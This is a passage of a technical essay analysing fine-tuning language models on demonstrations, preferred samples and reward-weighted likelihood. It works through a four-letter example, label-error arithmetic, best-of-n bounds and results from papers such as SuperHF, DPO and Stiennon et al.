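Now follow the weight of the true reward. It never falls to zero, because the true reward accepts every demonstration, and it doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes it equals $2^M$. A single weight cannot exceed the total, so

$$2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|, \qquad M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|.$$

With a million candidate rewards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. It doesn't need to know when it makes one, because it doubles the weight of every candidate that still fits the demonstrations and under which its answer would have been wrong. The bound therefore holds for every candidate that fits all the demonstrations, including the true reward.

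To get a policy for new questions, the learner goes through the dataset once and saves the answering rule that it used at each step. For a new question, it picks one of these $m$ rules at random. With always-correct demonstrations and probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error rate is at most

$$\frac{16\log|\mathcal{R}| + 12\log(2/\delta)}{m}.$$

For a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 4%. The formula does not depend on the number of possible answers or the number of correct ones. If the demonstrator sometimes errs, the update can lower weights instead of setting them to zero, but the bound then shrinks more slowly as data accumulate, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ in the worst case. Syed and Schapire published a similar method in 2007 for a more general problem, but it needs repeated passes over the data, and its bound shrinks at the slower rate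 even when the demonstrator is perfect.

### What it costs to see only one correct answer

The bound of $\log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$ is useful only for a finite class. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) examines which infinite classes can be learned. PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", is the standard theory of learning from random examples. The paper compares three kinds of training data: the complete set of correct answers to each question, yes-or-no feedback on an answer the learner proposes, and a single demonstration.

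Demonstrations can be much less informative than seeing every correct answer to a question or asking whether a particular answer is correct. Suppose the possible answers are 1, 2 and 3. Under all but one of the hypotheses, 1 is correct for every question, together with either 2 or 3 depending on the question. Under the remaining hypothesis, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. A learner can tell which kind of hypothesis is true by seeing all the correct answers to one question, or by asking once whether 1 is correct. It can then always be right by answering 1 to every question in the first case or 2 in the second. But a demonstrator who never gives the answer 1 can produce the same pattern of 2s and 3s in either case. A learner that sees only these demonstrations may always be wrong if it answers 1 to new questions, and may be wrong half the time if it guesses between 2 and 3. If the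 supply of questions is unlimited, no number of demonstrations helps.

This is consistent with the mistake bound, because the class has $2^q + 1$ members for $q$ questions, which makes $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ about $q$.

Even when a class can be learned from demonstrations, it may take far more of them than it would complete answer sets. Let $\ell$ be the largest number of correct answers to any question. When the set of possible answers is finite, the number of complete answer sets needed for error $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$, while the number of demonstrations can grow as $1/\varepsilon^\ell$. If questions have up to three correct answers, cutting the error to a tenth can take 1,000 times as many demonstrations, but only about ten times as many complete answer sets. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the exponent $\ell$ is unavoidable for some classes, but other classes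 of similar complexity have a smaller one. The bound is too large to be useful for a task like writing a letter, which may have a billion acceptable versions. They also prove that once $\ell$ has no upper limit, no complexity measure of the usual kind can separate the learnable classes from the rest.

All of this assumes that some hypothesis in the class is exactly right. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) drops that assumption and counts the learner's mistakes beyond the number of questions on which the best hypothesis has the wrong answer set. For one class of only three hypotheses, these extra mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of questions when the learner sees only demonstrations. If the learner also finds out whether its own answer was correct, they grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of questions. With complete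 answer sets, they stay below a constant for this class. I find the result for demonstrations alone the most worrying of the theoretical results for anyone who hopes to learn that way, because nobody can write down a class that is sure to contain the exact standard for a good letter.

Allowing several answers at test time makes the task easier. If the learner may give $k$ answers and only the best one counts, the mistake bound of Joshi and colleagues falls to $\log_{k+1}|\mathcal{R}|$. For a million candidates and three answers, that is at most 9 mistakes instead of 19. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, find a larger gain when the demonstrator is unreliable. If a question has two possible answers and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time, a learner that must commit to one answer has to work out which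 answer the demonstrator favors. This takes a number of demonstrations of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, or 10,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A learner allowed two answers can give both, and for any demonstrator, two answers are enough to reduce the number of demonstrations needed to order $1/\varepsilon$.

### From the theorems to language models

The theorems don't establish that SFT uses the wrong objective for large networks, although Joshi and colleagues lean that way when they suggest that matching the demonstrator may be impossible in practice. A reward network with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each gives $\log_2|\mathcal{R}| \le 32N$. For a billion parameters, the learner's guarantee is uninformative with fewer than about 500 billion demonstrations. The guarantee for maximum likelihood over a policy network of the same size needs more than 100 billion, so it is just as uninformative in practice.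 Counting parameters therefore gives no useful reason to favour either approach, and Joshi and colleagues leave open how a class of transformer policies compares with a class of transformer rewards.

The assumption about the demonstrator is also more plausible than it was when people wrote all the demonstrations. Developers now often generate them with another language model, in which case a network of known size did produce the data. Pre-training also matters, because fine-tuning then starts from a model that already gives most of its probability to sensible answers, rather than from an arbitrary member of a policy class. Neither failure example includes an equivalent of pre-training. Joshi and colleagues list the value of pre-training knowledge among their open questions.

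Their learner is also impossible to run as written. It stores one weight per candidate reward, up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ weights for the billion-parameter network. For each question, it must also search all possible texts for the one whose supporting rewards have the largest total weight. They hope for heuristic versions but report no experiment with a language model.

Nobody appears to have tried the weight-doubling learner on a language model since. According to *Beyond Imitation* (2025), developers train language models on demonstrations almost exclusively with SFT. A few methods share part of the idea. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes one called RARO, which trains a language model together with a critic on pairs of expert answers and the model's own answers. The hedging learner similarly looks for rewards that separate its answers from the demonstrator's,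 then adjusts its answers to those rewards. But RARO uses one trained critic instead of a weighted class of candidates, so the mistake bound does not carry over to it.

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) also trains on the model's own samples using only demonstrations, and reports significant improvements over SFT on several benchmarks. Its reward comes from the SFT model, so the reward could inherit a wrong preference that likelihood training left in that model. The improvements suggest that demonstrations contain more information than SFT extracts, but are poor evidence for the failures Joshi and colleagues describe, because on-policy training could help for other reasons, such as correcting mistakes the model makes in its own samples.

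## When the preferred sample is itself bad

The theorems about maximum likelihood assumed correct demonstrations, but the winner of a comparison may be bad. When both samples come from the model being trained, we can calculate that SFT on the winners improves the model on average but makes some bad outputs more likely.

### What SFT learns from the winners of pairs

Suppose the reference model writes two outputs for a prompt, a labeller picks the better one, and developers fine-tune on it. Let $W(y)$ be the probability that output $y$ beats a fresh sample from the reference model, with a tie counting as half a win:

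$$W(y) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, P(y \text{ beats } y').$$

An output $y$ can become the target in two ways. Either the model draws $y$ first and it beats the second sample, or the model draws $y$ second and it beats the first. Each has probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,W(y)$, so the targets follow the distribution

$$p(y) = 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,W(y).$$

With enough data and a model that can fit it, SFT therefore brings the model's probabilities close to $p$.

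In the example of the letter to the landlord, suppose the model can write only four versions. A1 and A2 are acceptable and have reward 1. P invents the date the boiler failed and has reward 0.5. Q threatens to withhold the rent and has reward 0. P loses to A1 and A2, ties with another copy of itself and beats Q, so $W(P) = 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.6$ and $p(P) = 2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$.

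| Letter | Reward | Reference model | Chance of beating a fresh sample | After training on winners | After training with 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (acceptable) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.148 |
| A2 (acceptable) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.148 |
| P (poor) | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.448 |
| Q (worse) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.256 |

Training on correctly labelled winners raises the average reward from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers the share of bad letters from 80% to 64%. But the letter with the invented date rises from 40% to 48% and becomes the most likely letter, so a user who always takes the model's most likely output would get it every time. The acceptable letters total 36% but have only 18% each, and splitting probability among several good answers makes it easier for a bad one to be the most likely.

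An output gains probability whenever $W(y)$ is above one half, meaning it beats more than half of what the model already writes, even if it is unusable. When the great majority of a model's outputs are bad, the best of the bad ones therefore gain probability.

The formula also means that one round of training on winners can at most double an output's probability, because $W(y)$ cannot exceed 1. If acceptable letters are 1% of what the model writes, they will be at most 2% afterwards. The sizes of the rewards have no effect, because the labeller's choice depends only on their order. The figures would be the same whether P had one trivial slip and a reward of 0.99, or a reward of 0.01.

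### Wrong labels

If the labeller picks the wrong output with probability $e$, the targets follow a mixture of the correct winner distribution and the reference model:

$$p_e(y) = (1 - 2e)\,p(y) + 2e\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

An error rate of 20% therefore cancels 40% of the effect of training. In the example, the acceptable letters rise to 29.6% instead of 36%, and the threatening letter falls to 25.6% instead of 16%. At an error rate of 50%, training has no effect.

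A 20% error rate is realistic for a difficult task. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts at OpenAI. They trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. The labellers still agreed with one another only 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two people who err independently at rate $e$ agree with probability $1 - 2e(1-e)$, so 72% agreement implies an error rate of about 17%. (Some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste, in which case neither label is wrong.)

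In one comparison, which they chose to illustrate a hard case, both summaries are flawed. In the post, a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary states that she is unsure whether to try on dresses, which she never wrote. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. Most comparisons in the dataset had a single labeller, so either summary could have become the preferred sample.

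### Choosing from more than two samples

For best of n, suppose a share $b$ of the model's outputs is bad, and the scorer ranks every acceptable output above every bad one. The top-ranked of $n$ samples is then bad only if all $n$ are bad, which happens with probability $b^n$. For $b = 0.8$, this is 64% with two samples, 41% with four, 17% with eight and 3% with sixteen.

Drawing more samples helps much less on hard prompts. If 99% of the outputs for a prompt are bad, the best of sixteen is still bad 85% of the time, and if all of them are bad, the best one always is. An average over prompts can hide this. Suppose 60% of outputs are bad for half the prompts and 100% for the other half. The average is again 80%, but the best of sixteen is bad for about 50% of prompts, not 3%. A fixed standard like the one the Aryabhata developers used would drop the prompts whose outputs are all bad.

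The usual measure of success, the win rate, doesn't reveal any of this. Compare the best of $n$ samples with one more sample from the same model. That makes $n + 1$ draws from one distribution, and each is equally likely to be the best, so the extra one wins with probability $1/(n+1)$ and the best of $n$ wins with probability

$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

This gives a win rate of 67% for two samples, 80% for four and 94% for sixteen. The formula doesn't include the share of bad outputs, so a model that writes only bad letters, no two equally bad, would show the same win rates over its earlier version as a model that writes only good ones.

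Best-of-n selection also stays fairly close to the reference model. Researchers have long computed its KL divergence from the reference model as

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 0.19 for two samples and 1.84 for sixteen. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound rather than the exact value, and that $n/(n+1)$ is likewise an upper bound on the win rate. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs and one is better. Its KL divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The four-letter example also falls short of both bounds, with a KL divergence of 0.15 and a win rate of 64%, because the same letter can come up twice.

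The distinction hardly matters for long texts. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is off by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ if no single output has a probability above $\delta$, and any particular long text has a tiny probability. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives both expressions as exact values for a continuous distribution and makes the same observation about real models.

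### Drawing fresh samples each round

Repeated training can make bad winners less common. After one round, the model writes fewer bad letters, so the developer can draw new pairs from it, collect new labels and train again. Each round squares the share of bad outputs, which falls from 0.8 to 0.64, 0.41, 0.17 and 0.03. Four rounds of pairs reach the same share as one round of best-of-sixteen, but use eight samples per prompt instead of sixteen.

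| Rounds | A1 and A2 together | P | Q | Bad share | Bad share with 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The letter with the invented date becomes more likely in the first round and less likely in every later one, because by then the model writes enough good letters to beat it. From the third round on, the most likely letter is an acceptable one. So the damage in the example comes from stopping after one round. Training longer on the first round's winners would not help, because it would only bring the model closer to the distribution in which 64% of letters are bad.

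But fresh sampling needs new labels in every round, and wrong labels slow progress considerably, as the last column shows. Labels also tend to get worse as the samples become more alike. Stiennon and colleagues report agreement rates of about 85% for their best labellers on the easiest comparisons, but about 65% for their weakest labellers on two varied samples from a single trained model, the kind of pair fresh sampling produces. These calculations also treat errors as random, but if labellers consistently like a particular fault, such as a confident invented detail, each round makes it more common.

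Fresh rounds also worsen the loss of acceptable alternatives. Suppose A1 is very slightly better than A2 and the labellers always notice. After four rounds, A1 has a probability of 81% and A2 only 16%, although they started out equally likely and a tenant could send either. With more rounds, A2's probability approaches zero.

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) tested a procedure of this kind in *SuperHF*, using LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. In each round, the model writes a batch of, for example, sixteen answers, a reward model scores them, and the model takes one training step on the best. A KL penalty keeps it close to the original model. When training started from a version of LLaMA that could already follow instructions, the trained model's answers scored higher on a held-out reward model than the best of sixteen answers without this training. Repeated rounds therefore seem to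 improve answers more than a single selection does, at least as measured by a reward model.

Without the KL penalty, the model reached the highest rewards, but its answers to different prompts also became very similar. Some repeated the same apology or claimed to come from a large technology company's support team. With the penalty, the reward was slightly lower and the answers were about as varied as the original model's. The training took about six times as long as reinforcement learning, mainly because of the extra sampling. However, the researchers had not tried to make it fast, and it needed far less tuning.

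### Experiments that trained on the winners directly

Few early experiments included the obvious baseline of fine-tuning on the labellers' preferred samples. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) included it in *Direct Preference Optimization* and called it Preferred-FT. They started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, and trained it further on the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 then judged the resulting summaries against human-written ones. Preferred-FT did not significantly improve on the starting model. Reinforcement learning with a reward model beat the human summaries 57% of the time, and DPO, whose loss uses both the winner and the loser of each pair, beat them about 61% of the time.

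The arithmetic above makes the Preferred-FT result unsurprising. With perfect labels, a model that matches the winners of pairs beats the reference model two-thirds of the time. With 17% wrong labels, that falls to 61%, and a judge who errs equally often would measure about 57%. These figures are rough because the pairs came from several other models and from human writers, and the evaluation compared the model's summaries with human ones. But they suggest that one round of training on winners should bring only a small gain, which an experiment could easily miss.

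For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues had no fine-tuned model to start from, so they first trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the preferred replies in a dataset of 170,000 conversations (Preferred-FT). DPO was the only computationally efficient method they tested that beat the dataset's preferred replies. One would also expect Preferred-FT not to beat them, because a model that copies the distribution of preferred replies perfectly can only tie with them. Drawing 128 replies from the Preferred-FT model and keeping the one a reward model scored highest did about as well as DPO. The model could evidently write better replies than it usually did, but SFT had not made them common enough.

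*SuperHF* provides the best evidence that fine-tuning only on preferred samples can work well. As a baseline, Mukobi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred answer from each of 49,516 pairs. When GPT-4 compared eight models two at a time, the baseline was competitive in the overall ranking, while both models trained by reinforcement learning did noticeably worse. The best SuperHF model ranked first overall but lost to the baseline head to head. GPT-4's preferences were also inconsistent: the baseline lost to another model, Alpaca, which lost to that same SuperHF model.

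This is probably because the preferred answers were much better than anything LLaMA-7B would normally have written, since it had no training in following instructions. The formula for $p(y)$ assumes that the model being trained also wrote the samples. If a stronger model wrote them and only 30% of its outputs are bad, 9% of the winners are bad, and a weaker model that starts with 80% bad outputs can in principle go straight to 9%. Most of that gain, the fall from 80% to 30%, comes from copying a better model, and only the fall from 30% to 9% comes from choosing the winners. So the objection to training on winners is weaker when a model learns from a better model's samples than when it learns from its own.

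### When human demonstrations are the bad targets

Human-written targets can also be poor. Stiennon and colleagues gave this as one of three reasons for doubting maximum likelihood. Another was that it treats major and minor errors equally. The third was that a model trained on human text has to continue its own text in use, and may handle its own mistakes badly because it never saw any in training.

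Their experiment, now a historical one, used models based on GPT-3. They fine-tuned models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then trained some of them further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model fitted to the comparisons. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

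Part of this is due to length, because the models trained with feedback wrote longer summaries and the labellers liked them. After the researchers adjusted for length, the feedback models' preference rates fell by about 5%, but the 6.7-billion-parameter one still beat the human summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained roughly a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

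The ratings suggest that the supervised model had learned its targets well and that the targets were the problem. Labellers gave the top score of 7 to 23% of the human-written summaries and 20% of those by the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, compared with 45% for the model of the same size trained with human feedback. But the experiment doesn't show that the loss was at fault. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would have required labellers to spend a similar amount of time writing good demonstrations, which they considered too expensive. They also don't report results for a model fine-tuned on the summaries labellers preferred.

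A second dataset, of news articles, shows more clearly how demonstrations go wrong. Its reference summaries are the "highlights" from news websites. Labellers rated them 5.54 out of 7 on average, lower than the 6.23 they gave the first three sentences of the article. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labellers had rated the three sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. Although competent journalists wrote these summaries, an SFT model trained on them learns to add facts that its source doesn't contain.

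Translation has the same problem. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, compared human reference translations with those of GPT-4 and of ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. They used about 2,000 sentences in each direction between English and five other languages, and two automatic metrics that score a translation without consulting a reference. These are the scores from one of them, KIWI-XXL:

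| Translation | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 85.31 | 87.85 |
| ALMA | 88.33 | 85.62 |
| GPT-4 | 89.21 | 87.30 |

The metric rated ALMA's translation above the reference for 73% of sentences translated into English, and GPT-4's for 79%. For translation out of English, the references were better on average. The into-English result probably overstates how bad the references are, because the sentences in this dataset, FLORES-200, were written in English and translators produced the other versions. An English reference is therefore usually the original text, and it scores lower wherever the translator added something. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the Chinese sentence explains that the CEP is a Haitian electoral council, but the English one has only the abbreviation. The English sentence is still a poor target for a model learning to translate the Chinese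 one.

Models trained with SFT often do better than their training data, although Xu and colleagues conclude that SFT inherently limits a model to the quality of that data. Their conclusion is right about averages, because if a model matches its targets exactly, its samples are on average as good as the targets. But ALMA had learned from human translations, some of them from this dataset, and it still scored above the references when translating into English. In the news experiment, T5, an older supervised model trained on the highlights, scored 5.92 while the highlights scored 5.54, partly because it copied a lot from the article. A model that writes only its most likely output can leave out mistakes that individual writers make in different ways, but not when most writers make the same mistake or when a bad output is the most likely one, as with the four letters.

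If human references are often worse than a good model's translations, one could train on the best available translation instead. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *M2PO*, tried both, fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter translation model on either the human reference or the top-ranked of eight candidate translations for each of about 20,000 sentences. Half the candidates came from the model itself and half from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers measured quality with XCOMET, an automatic metric, and also measured coverage, another language model's estimate of how much of the source's meaning the translation preserves. Two other methods, CPO, which Xu and colleagues introduced, and the paper's own method, M2PO, also train on losing candidates. M2PO uses several pairs per sentence and an extra check for missing or invented content.

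| Training | Coverage | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09 | 87.16 |
| SFT on top-ranked candidates | 96.81 | 87.79 |
| SFT on human references | 97.06 | 87.72 |
| CPO | 97.13 | 88.59 |
| M2PO | 97.87 | 89.67 |

The choice of target made almost no difference to SFT. Human references gave slightly better coverage and top-ranked candidates gave slightly better XCOMET scores, but the margins were too small to mean much. Training on either target improved on the starting model but fell short of the methods that also used losing candidates. The translation results of Agrawal and colleagues showed the same pattern.

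Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to maximum likelihood, which cannot penalise small omissions. Their other results suggest that the scorer matters at least as much. KIWI-XXL, the metric behind their CPO baseline, often misses partial errors, so the translation it prefers can be the worse one. For a German notice asking people to recycle only completely emptied containers, it gave 69 to a translation that left out both "only" and "completely", and 45 to one that left out just "completely". Although CPO also trains on losing candidates, 6.1% of its translations were partly unfaithful, compared with 6.2% for SFT and 3.0% for M2PO. Without its extra check, M2PO's coverage dropped to 96.99, slightly below that of plain SFT on human references.

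## Weighting the likelihood by reward

Training on winners uses only the order of the outputs, whereas a reward-weighted objective also uses the size of each reward. Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the fixed distribution that produced the samples, such as the reference model, an older model or a group of human writers. Training then maximises

$$J_w(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,w(r(x,y))\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big],$$

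where $w$ turns a reward into a weight that is never negative. In code this is the SFT loss with each sample's term multiplied by its weight.

### What the weights do to each output

Take a single prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. Let $Z = \sum_y \mu(y)\,w(y)$ be the average weight, assume it is above zero, and define $p^*(y) = \mu(y)\,w(y)/Z$, which sums to one. Then

$$J_w(\pi) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,w(y) \log \pi(y) = Z \sum_y p^*(y) \log \pi(y) = Z \Big[\sum_y p^*(y)\log p^*(y) - \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, \pi)\Big].$$

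The first term in the bracket doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = p^*$. So the optimum is $p^*$, the sampling distribution multiplied by the weights and rescaled.

An output therefore gains probability exactly when its weight is above the average weight $Z$. Training on the winners of pairs is a special case in which $\mu$ is the reference model and the weight is $2W(y)$, where $W(y)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a fresh sample.

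Here are the results of three weightings for the four letters to the landlord, where A1 and A2 are acceptable, P is poor and Q is worse:

| Training | A1 and A2 together | P | Q | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Winners of pairs | 0.360 | 0.480 | 0.160 | 0.600 |
| Weight $r$ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.750 |
| Weight $r + 1$ | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.500 |
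| Weight $\exp(r/0.25)$ | 0.765 | 0.207 | 0.028 | 0.868 |

When the weight is the raw reward, the average reward nearly doubles, but P rises from 40% to 50% and is still the most likely single letter. P rises because its reward, though only 0.5, is above the average weight of 0.4. On fixed data, a positive weight on a bad sample can make it more likely.

Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which letters are good, but it undoes more than half of the improvement in average reward. The weights become 2, 1.5 and 1, which are proportionally closer together, and adding a very large constant would leave the model almost unchanged. Exponential weights avoid this because $\exp((r+c)/\beta) = \exp(c/\beta)\exp(r/\beta)$, and the factor $\exp(c/\beta)$ cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. However, they are sensitive to the scale of the reward, since doubling all rewards has the same effect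 as halving $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ rather than 0.25, even exponential weights raise P slightly, to 41%.

The model's output depends on the data as well as the weights. If the dataset for this prompt contained only P and Q, in equal numbers, the exponential weights would push the model towards writing P 88% of the time.

### From robot control to text

Reward weighting is older than language models. In 1997, Dayan and Hinton showed how to treat reward as if it were a probability, which requires rewards to be positive. Their method uses expectation-maximisation, a two-step statistical procedure. It computes each sample's share of the total reward, fits a new policy to the samples using those shares as weights, and repeats with fresh samples.

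Each round raises the average reward or leaves it unchanged. With the raw reward as the weight, the average goes from $\mathbb{E}[r]$ to $\mathbb{E}[r^2]/\mathbb{E}[r]$, which is never smaller. For the four letters, it rises from 0.4 to 0.75. P would fall to 20% after three rounds and 11% after four.

A fixed dataset allows only the first of these rounds. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) applies the method to language models in this setting and justifies it by a lower bound on the average reward. Since $z \ge 1 + \log z$ for any positive $z$,

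$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[r\,\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[r \log \frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big],$$

and the right-hand side is the reward-weighted objective plus terms that training cannot change. The bound is exact only when $\pi$ equals $\mu$. For the four letters it guarantees an average reward of about 0.63 where the true value is 0.75, and the distribution that maximises it still writes a bad letter half the time, although an average reward of 1 was possible.

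In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) used exponential weights to teach a robot arm which motor commands produce a desired movement at the least cost. Gradient methods were too slow for learning during operation, and random search could try commands that are unsafe for a physical robot. The weight was $\exp(-\tau \cdot \text{cost})$, with $\tau$ reset each round to one over the weighted average cost, so the weights became more selective as the arm improved. In a small example, learning was four times as fast as with a fixed $\tau$. Because the policy was a linear function plus Gaussian noise, maximising the weighted likelihood reduced to weighted least squares, hence "regression" in the name. After about two hours of simulated practice, a three-jointed arm produced commands almost identical to the mathematically optimal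 ones. A seven-jointed arm followed its path nearly as well after six hours, though its commands were further from the optimum.

Their problem also had many acceptable answers, since infinitely many motor commands can produce the same acceleration. The average of two valid commands can be invalid, so they split the arm's range of positions into small regions where averaging valid commands gave another valid command, and used the cost function to choose among the valid commands.

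*Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi et al., 2016) applied the idea to text and speech. Its method samples directly from the weighted distribution instead of weighting samples from a model. It draws altered versions $y$ of a reference output $y^*$ with probability proportional to $\exp(r(y, y^*)/\tau)$, where $r$ is minus the number of edits that separate $y$ from $y^*$, and trains on them by ordinary maximum likelihood. At $\tau = 0$, every sample is $y^*$ itself and the method is SFT.

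For speech recognition, the share of wrong speech sounds fell from 22.2% to 19.9% at $\tau = 0.9$, a setting at which nearly every target contained errors. For English-to-French translation, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose only from 36.5 to 36.9. These results are good evidence that a model can learn from imperfect targets if the worse ones are rarer. They do little to answer the objection about acceptable alternatives, because the reward still measures distance from one reference. Replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday" counts as one edit, as does replacing "broken" with "out". The edits in the speech experiment were random, so some of the gain probably came from making the model less confident rather than from showing it other good answers.

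### Why subtracting a baseline helps

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) replaced the reward in the exponent with the advantage, which is the reward minus the average for the same situation. The method also reused samples from earlier policies and capped very large weights. It scored much higher than plain reward-weighted regression on simulated bodies that learn to run or hop. Averaged over five training runs, the two-legged walker scored 5,813 instead of 406, and the one-legged hopper 3,405 instead of 605. On the hardest body, a humanoid, the new method scored 4,996 and the older one 509, but SAC, a more complex reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached 8,048.

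These gaps reflect all the changes together, but performance still dropped noticeably when the researchers removed only the baseline. Subtracting a baseline leaves the ratio of weights within a prompt unchanged, but it changes how much each prompt counts in the total loss. Suppose an easy prompt has two samples with rewards 1.0 and 0.9, and a hard prompt has two with rewards 0.1 and 0. At $\beta = 0.25$, the weights are 54.6 and 36.6 for the easy prompt, and 1.49 and 1 for the hard one. The ratio within each prompt is the same, so the two targets have the same shape, but the easy prompt counts 37 times as much in the total loss. A model that could fit every prompt perfectly would reach the same solution with or without the baseline. A real network shares its parameters among prompts and trains for a limited time, so without the baseline it would mostly learn the easy prompt. After subtracting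 each prompt's average reward, both prompts have weights of 1.22 and 0.82.

Peng and colleagues also trained policies on fixed datasets of a million steps. These policies matched or beat the ones that had produced the data. In this setting, they describe their method as imitation that favours actions with higher advantages. Reward-weighted SFT does something similar with a language model.

### The same target as reinforcement learning

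Exponential weights also connect SFT to the usual form of reinforcement learning, which maximises reward minus a KL penalty. For one prompt, let

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta).$$

Putting the reward and the penalty into one sum gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)} = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

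Only the last term depends on $\pi$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It also maximizes the weighted likelihood when the samples come from the reference model and the weight is $\exp(r/\beta)$. Mukobi and colleagues interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

The last row of the table is therefore the target of reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.25$, and 23.5% of its letters are still bad. Eliminating them would raise the average reward from 0.87 to 1, but it would raise the KL penalty by more, from 0.20 to 0.40. With $\beta = 0.1$, only 1.3% of the letters are bad.

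The position of the KL penalty matters too. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi and colleagues add $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ to the SFT loss on the selected samples, with the reference model first. If we trained to convergence on one batch, the optimum would be a mixture, with a share $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the reference model's outputs left as they were. Even if every selected letter were acceptable, a $\beta$ of 0.25 would keep 20% of the original distribution and so 16% bad letters. (Their procedure takes one step per batch and then draws new samples, so it need not settle there.)

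### When the model cannot reach the target

Weighted likelihood minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, while reinforcement learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. If the model can represent the shared optimum $\pi^*$, both divergences are zero there. Otherwise the two methods can produce very different models.

Suppose a letter has an opening and a closing, each of which can be formal or friendly. A letter whose parts match has reward 1, and a mixed letter has reward 0. The reference model writes all four combinations equally often. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target gives each matching letter 49% and each mixed letter about 1%. Now suppose the model can only choose the opening and closing independently.

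| | Formal throughout | Friendly throughout | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Best fit by weighted likelihood | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Best fit by reinforcement learning | 96% | under 0.1% | 4% |

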